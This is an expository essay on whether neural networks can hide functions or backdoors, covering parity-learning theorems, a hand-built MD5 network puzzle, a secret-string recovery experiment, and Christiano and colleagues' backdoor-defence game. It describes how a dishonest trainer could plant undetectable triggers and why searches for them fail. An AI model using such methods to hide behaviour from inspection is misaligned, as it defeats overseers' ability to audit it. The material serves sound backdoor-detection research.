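A neural network can compute anything that an ordinary program can compute efficiently. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), a program that runs for T steps needs a network of size at most about T². The weights can therefore contain a cipher together with its key, arranged so that nobody could efficiently work out what the network does by inspecting it. The hopeful argument is that gradient descent from random weights should almost never arrive at such a network. Each step follows the slope of the loss, and the loss for a cryptographic function has almost no slope, because a nearly correct guess at the key predicts no better than a completely wrong one.

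This argument is strongest for ordinary training, in which nobody is trying to hide anything. It gives no protection against someone who sets or edits the weights by hand, since that person doesn't need a slope for gradient descent to follow. Someone who controls only the training data still depends on gradient descent, but can choose data that create a slope where there would otherwise be none. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect.

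### Functions that give no slope

Parity is the best-studied example. Suppose the labels y are the parity of a hidden subset of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the network's output is f. With the loss ½(f − y)², the gradient for one weight θ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

Only the second term depends on the labels. As with statistical queries, the squares of this term, summed over all 2^n possible subsets, equal the average of (∂f/∂θ)². If that average is 1 and there are 128 bits, the term's typical size is 2^−64, or about 5 × 10^−20. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 by about 10^−16, so a computer would calculate practically the same gradient whatever the secret was.

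Abbe and Sandon proved that whole training runs fail, which a tiny gradient at one point doesn't establish, since many small steps might add up. Their theorem covers gradient descent on any network of polynomial size, from any starting weights chosen without knowledge of the secret. It assumes that Gaussian noise with variance at least 2^(−n/10) disturbs each step, and it limits the step size and the size of the derivatives. Under these conditions, for large enough n, the network's accuracy after fewer than 2^(n/10) steps is within 2^(−n/10) of coin flipping. If 1,000 bits is large enough, the theorem rules out success within 10^30 steps, even when the noise has a standard deviation of only about 10^−15. Noise that small in the labels would make no difference to Gaussian elimination, so the failure comes from gradient descent and not from the data.

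Abbe and Sandon extended the result to other families of functions by using a quantity they call cross-predictability. For functions F and F′ drawn independently from the family, with outputs of +1 or −1, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,F(x)F'(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

The cross-predictability of a family of functions is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from it. If it shrinks faster than one over every power of the number of input bits, n, noisy gradient descent on a network of polynomial size can't learn the family in polynomially many steps. Parities of random subsets of the input bits meet this condition, because their cross-predictability is 2^−n, the probability of drawing the same subset twice. Parities of a fixed number of bits, such as three, remain learnable.

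No efficient method can learn to predict a pseudorandom function from its outputs, so we don't need a theorem about gradients to show that gradient descent fails on the keyed family. Failure on parity reveals more about gradient descent, because another efficient algorithm can learn parity.

Abbe and Sandon also trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of a 13-by-13 grid, with labels that depended on whether the number of black squares was even. The network learned its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. They expect ordinary pictures to be different. The label "outdoors", for example, correlates with whether a corner pixel is sky blue. A random network can already partly detect that colour, which gives training a starting point.

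These results assume that the labels contain only the final answer. If the network also had to report the parity of the first two bits of the subset, then the first three, and so on, each answer would depend only on the previous answer and one more bit. An adversary who chose the data could supply steps like these for a parity, or perhaps for a cipher. Ordinary data might also contain such steps if it includes worked calculations.

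### The starting weights can change the answer

Abbe and Sandon's theorem depends on the noise. They also claimed that exact SGD, with one example per step and a carefully built starting network, can learn parities in polynomial time. Averaging over all inputs makes the gradient contributions cancel, but a single example's gradient still contains information about that example. The starting network can be built so that SGD's updates carry out another algorithm, and this works for any efficiently learnable family. Although the starting network doesn't need to contain the secret, someone has to design it, so this is closer to setting weights by hand than to ordinary training.

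The distribution of the random starting weights can matter too. The parity of all the input bits, known as the full parity, has no secret subset of bits to find, so bounds that depend on a large family of possible targets don't apply to it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) nevertheless proved that gradient descent with small perturbations fails on any fixed parity above a certain size in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This result can't extend to every starting distribution, because *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) showed that gradient descent can learn the full parity when each incoming weight is initially set to +1 or −1 at random.

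An example with four bits shows why this helps. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the full parity is the product of all four. A neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) outputs 4 when all the bits are +1, where the parity is +1. It outputs 2 on the four inputs with exactly one −1, where the parity is −1, and 0 on the other eleven inputs. The average of parity times output is therefore (4 − 8)/16 = −0.25, which gives gradient descent a nonzero signal for changing the neuron's outgoing weight. Changing the signs of the incoming weights can change the sign of this average but not its size.

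The signal shrinks slowly as bits are added. With 50 bits it is about 0.06, compared with a typical signal of about 1.5 × 10^−7 for a randomly chosen parity. Abbe and colleagues proved that with on the order of d⁴ neurons for d bits, a single full gradient step on the outgoing weights produces a network that gets the parity of every input right. They proved a similar result for parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, though these need more neurons.

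Gaussian starting weights, which are far more common, destroy the signal. The neuron's sum no longer depends only on how many bits match the signs of its weights, so contributions from even and odd inputs overlap and cancel almost completely. For one hidden layer and a simplified loss, Abbe and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent needs exponentially many steps from this start. In theory, adding Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights is harmless if its standard deviation is at most of order 1/d, but a large enough constant amount prevents learning. In experiments with 50 bits, deeper networks still learned something with noise of 0.1 or 0.2, but they didn't when the inputs were longer. Starting weights chosen from −2, −1, 1 and 2 didn't work either.

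The usual random initializations do seem to keep gradient descent from learning the full parity, but this is partly due to a choice that most practitioners make for other reasons. Parities are also recoverable, since anyone who suspected that a network computed one could find the subset with a few queries. The parity theorems support the hopeful argument by showing that gradient descent can learn only a narrow range of functions, but they don't show that every function in that range is easy to recover.

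### A hash function built by hand

Weights set by hand can implement functions that training would be very unlikely to find. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm published a network's complete weights. The network accepted text and returned 0 for almost every input. A university student named Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained it, because all the weights were whole numbers.

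The last two layers were readable. They compared a 16-byte value v, computed by the rest of the network, with a stored value x. For each byte, the comparison was

$$\max(0,v-x-1) - 2\max(0,v-x) + \max(0,v-x+1)$$

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The final neuron added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it was active only if every byte matched.

The rest was much harder. Alex turned the network into a large set of constraints and asked a solver to find a matching input. He merged neurons that just passed values along, which cut the problem from about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. A different type of solver reduced a later version to 20,000 variables but couldn't solve it either. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, guessed that the network computed a hash function, and compared its internal values with the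 outputs of common hash functions until he found that MD5 matched. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fixed-length value, and is designed to prevent anyone from working backwards from the value to the text.

Knowing the function did not reveal the input that produced a 1. Alex found a bug that made the network depart from MD5 on inputs longer than 32 characters, and spent days matching neurons to variables in the algorithm, but neither helped him reverse it. The answer was two English words separated by a space, which he found by trying combinations from a large enough word list. Jane Street had chosen an easy answer on purpose. If the answer had been a long random text, Alex could have predicted the network's output on any input and still never have found the one that produced a 1.

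This network was hard to recover even though its builders left its structure visible. Someone trying to hide the hash function could at least have disguised the whole numbers and the repeated blocks.

### Sixteen secret strings

In June 2026, an experiment described in a forum post tested whether ordinary training can produce a similar difficulty without any cryptography. The experimenters trained small networks to detect whether a string of bits belonged to a list of 16 secret strings, then tried to find those strings with full access to the weights. In the main comparison the strings had 28 bits, so the experimenters could check all 268 million possible inputs. The check confirmed that the networks had memorised their lists almost perfectly. In most designs, no other string scored as high as the lowest-scoring secret string.

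They used two kinds of training data. In the balanced data, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In the harder data, half were random strings and half were copies of secrets in which each bit was flipped with a certain probability. The correct label for a copy was "no" unless it happened to be on the list. Engineers call such near-misses hard negatives.

The search methods included hill-climbing, which starts from a random string and keeps any change of a bit that raises the network's output. Others followed gradients with respect to the input, or used the weights of individual neurons as starting guesses. Each method could use about 2% of the computation needed to try every string. Random guessing with that budget would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets. The table shows how many the best method found on average for networks with one, two or three hidden layers and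 different activation functions:

| Activation | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 | Balanced, 3 | Near-misses, 1 layer | Near-misses, 2 | Near-misses, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training on near-misses makes the search harder because it teaches the network to respond only to an exact match. A random string differs from any given secret in about 14 of its 28 bits, so training on balanced data almost never corrects the network for giving a high output one bit away from a secret. The output then tends to rise as the input gets closer to a secret, and hill-climbing follows that rise. With near-misses added, the secrets could still be found in networks with one hidden layer, but in several designs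 with two or three, the search did no better than random guessing.

The experimenters also trained a transformer to guess a network's secret strings from its weights, using thousands of networks with known secrets, and tested it on new ones. For networks with three hidden layers and 64-bit strings, its 16 best guesses included 1.82 of the 16 secrets on average, and its 1,024 best included 3.28. The signs of the first-layer weights alone gave 1.51, so the transformer added little when limited to 16 guesses. With 34-bit strings it overfitted and found almost nothing even with 1,024 guesses. For 48-bit strings and one hidden layer, it found 7.17 secrets with 16 guesses, but hill-climbing from the neurons' weights found 15.74.

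A general-purpose language model can read some things from weights without such special training. *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and collaborators had GPT-6 Astra examine a network's weights, and it worked out that the network had been trained to play the video game Pong. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. Recognising a task from the weights is also much easier than finding a few exact strings, because the structure of the whole network can reflect its task.

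The secret-string experiment exposes a gap in the hopeful argument. Training found the secrets easily because the data contained them, correctly labelled. A function can therefore have a strong gradient during training but no gradient to guide someone who later searches over its inputs. A task that requires memorising exact strings and rejecting similar ones is enough to produce such a function, even without a cipher.

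These results are only weak evidence that the secrets are impossible to extract efficiently, and nobody has proved that any of these networks is hard to search. The results all come from a single forum post, and the experiments used tiny networks, small budgets, and mostly general search methods. A method that followed signals through two or three layers might do much better, just as better extraction methods recovered networks that earlier ones could not.

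The networks did not resist every kind of recovery. A copy that always answers "no" agrees with a 28-bit network on all but 16 of 268 million strings, which is nearly perfect approximate recovery for random inputs and takes no effort. But the copy is wrong on every secret, so it is useless to someone who wants to know what the network responds to. The searcher in this experiment also had the exact weights, which amounts to complete functional recovery, and could run the network on any string, but lacked a way to go from a desired output back to an input. Estimating how often the network answers "yes" might be possible without finding any such input.

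The forum post *Eliciting bad contexts*, from January 2025, describes the same problem for language models. A model may behave well in one context and badly in a related one, and the task is to find the second context. A proposed text is easy to check by running the model. Commenters objected that enough optimisation can make a language model say almost anything, so a text that produces bad behaviour may be an artificial trick rather than a situation the model would encounter. The 16 strings avoid this ambiguity because the right answers are known, but that also makes them an easier test to score than anything in a real model.

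### Judging an input that has already arrived

Someone who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function f from an agreed class, such as decision trees of limited size. An input x* is then drawn at random from the distribution to serve as the trigger. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a second function f* from the same class, with

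$$\Pr_x\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. It sees the full description of the function and can draw further examples of its behaviour. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

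The order of the moves matters because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could start with a function that already treats the trigger specially, then remove the special treatment to get f*. The altered function would look like the normal one, so the defender would have no evidence of the change.

With unlimited computation, the defender's prospects depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of labels. For functions that say "yes" to at most 16 strings, it is 16. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

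$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender reaches it by learning a fresh copy of the function from examples, keeping the sample small enough that it probably misses every input the attacker changed. The copy then predicts what the original function would have done on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function received. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and changes to at most one input in a million, the proof gives a confidence of about 98.5%.

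This strategy can take exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy works whenever ε is below one over some fixed polynomial. Christiano and colleagues proved that every class that is efficiently learnable from random examples, whatever their distribution, is also efficiently defendable, because an efficient learner can replace the slow one. The reverse isn't true in general. In a class of 2^n random functions, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no suitable f* to choose, but no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. The proof of this counterexample gives every program access to a shared random function, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a version with ordinary pseudorandom functions also holds.

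If one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The obfuscation must rewrite circuits so that any two with the same behaviour are impossible to tell apart. Since networks can imitate such circuits, no efficient defence can work for all networks either under these assumptions.

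Lists of 16 strings are easy to learn in the sense the theorem needs, because a learner can remember the "yes" examples it has seen and answer "no" to everything else. The theorem therefore guarantees an efficient way to judge whether a given input is an implanted trigger, even when the function is written as a network that nobody can read. But it does not give a way to produce the strings, which is what the 2026 searches failed to do.

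Some classes allow a defence that doesn't involve learning. A decision tree tests one bit after another until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random, and the attacker changes the output on at most one input in 2^60. If f and f* disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that shares the bits tested on either path. The two paths must therefore test at least 60 bits in total. But a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with a probability of at most 1,000 × 2^−30, or about one in a million, so the path in f is almost certainly shorter than 30 and the path in f* longer. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by checking how deep the input goes in the tree.

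Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function arrived at its answer and doesn't run the function on other inputs. They would like similar defences for networks, but give an example where simple checks fail. Someone can rewrite a logical formula that has a single exceptional input so that each part receives only common patterns of values, even on that input.

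The game models a deliberate attacker whose method works for a random trigger. Ordinary training has no attacker, and the rare behaviour comes from the architecture and the data. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits, but much more plausible that it produces networks that are obfuscated in an informal sense. They point out that a developer can examine the whole training process. This makes the strings in the secret-string networks easy to recover, since anyone with the training data can read off the ones labelled "yes".

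### A test that training might find alone

ARC's plan to build explanations during training assumes that an explanation isn't much harder to find than the mechanism it explains. One argument for this is that an obfuscated program starts as a readable one, so a search that can reach the obfuscated version should be able to reach the readable version too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* notes the complication that an explanation can be much longer than the rules that produce the behaviour. The Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining one regularity in it might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC suggests other ways to find explanations in such cases.

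Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a harder example, which involves prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a and calculating whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes pass for every a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

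Suppose a network trained by gradient descent to recognise primes learned the Fermat test. Nothing in it would be encrypted, and someone could understand every step of its calculation. But it would accept the composite number 561 for a different reason than it accepts primes, and the calculation wouldn't show which reason applied. More complicated tests can separate the two cases, but ARC sees no obvious automatic way to get to them from the Fermat test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests without such exceptions.

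ARC knew of no counterexample to the claim that, when two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same output of a function, some efficient method can tell them apart. Even so, it gave only about a 20% chance that a formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough for its purposes.
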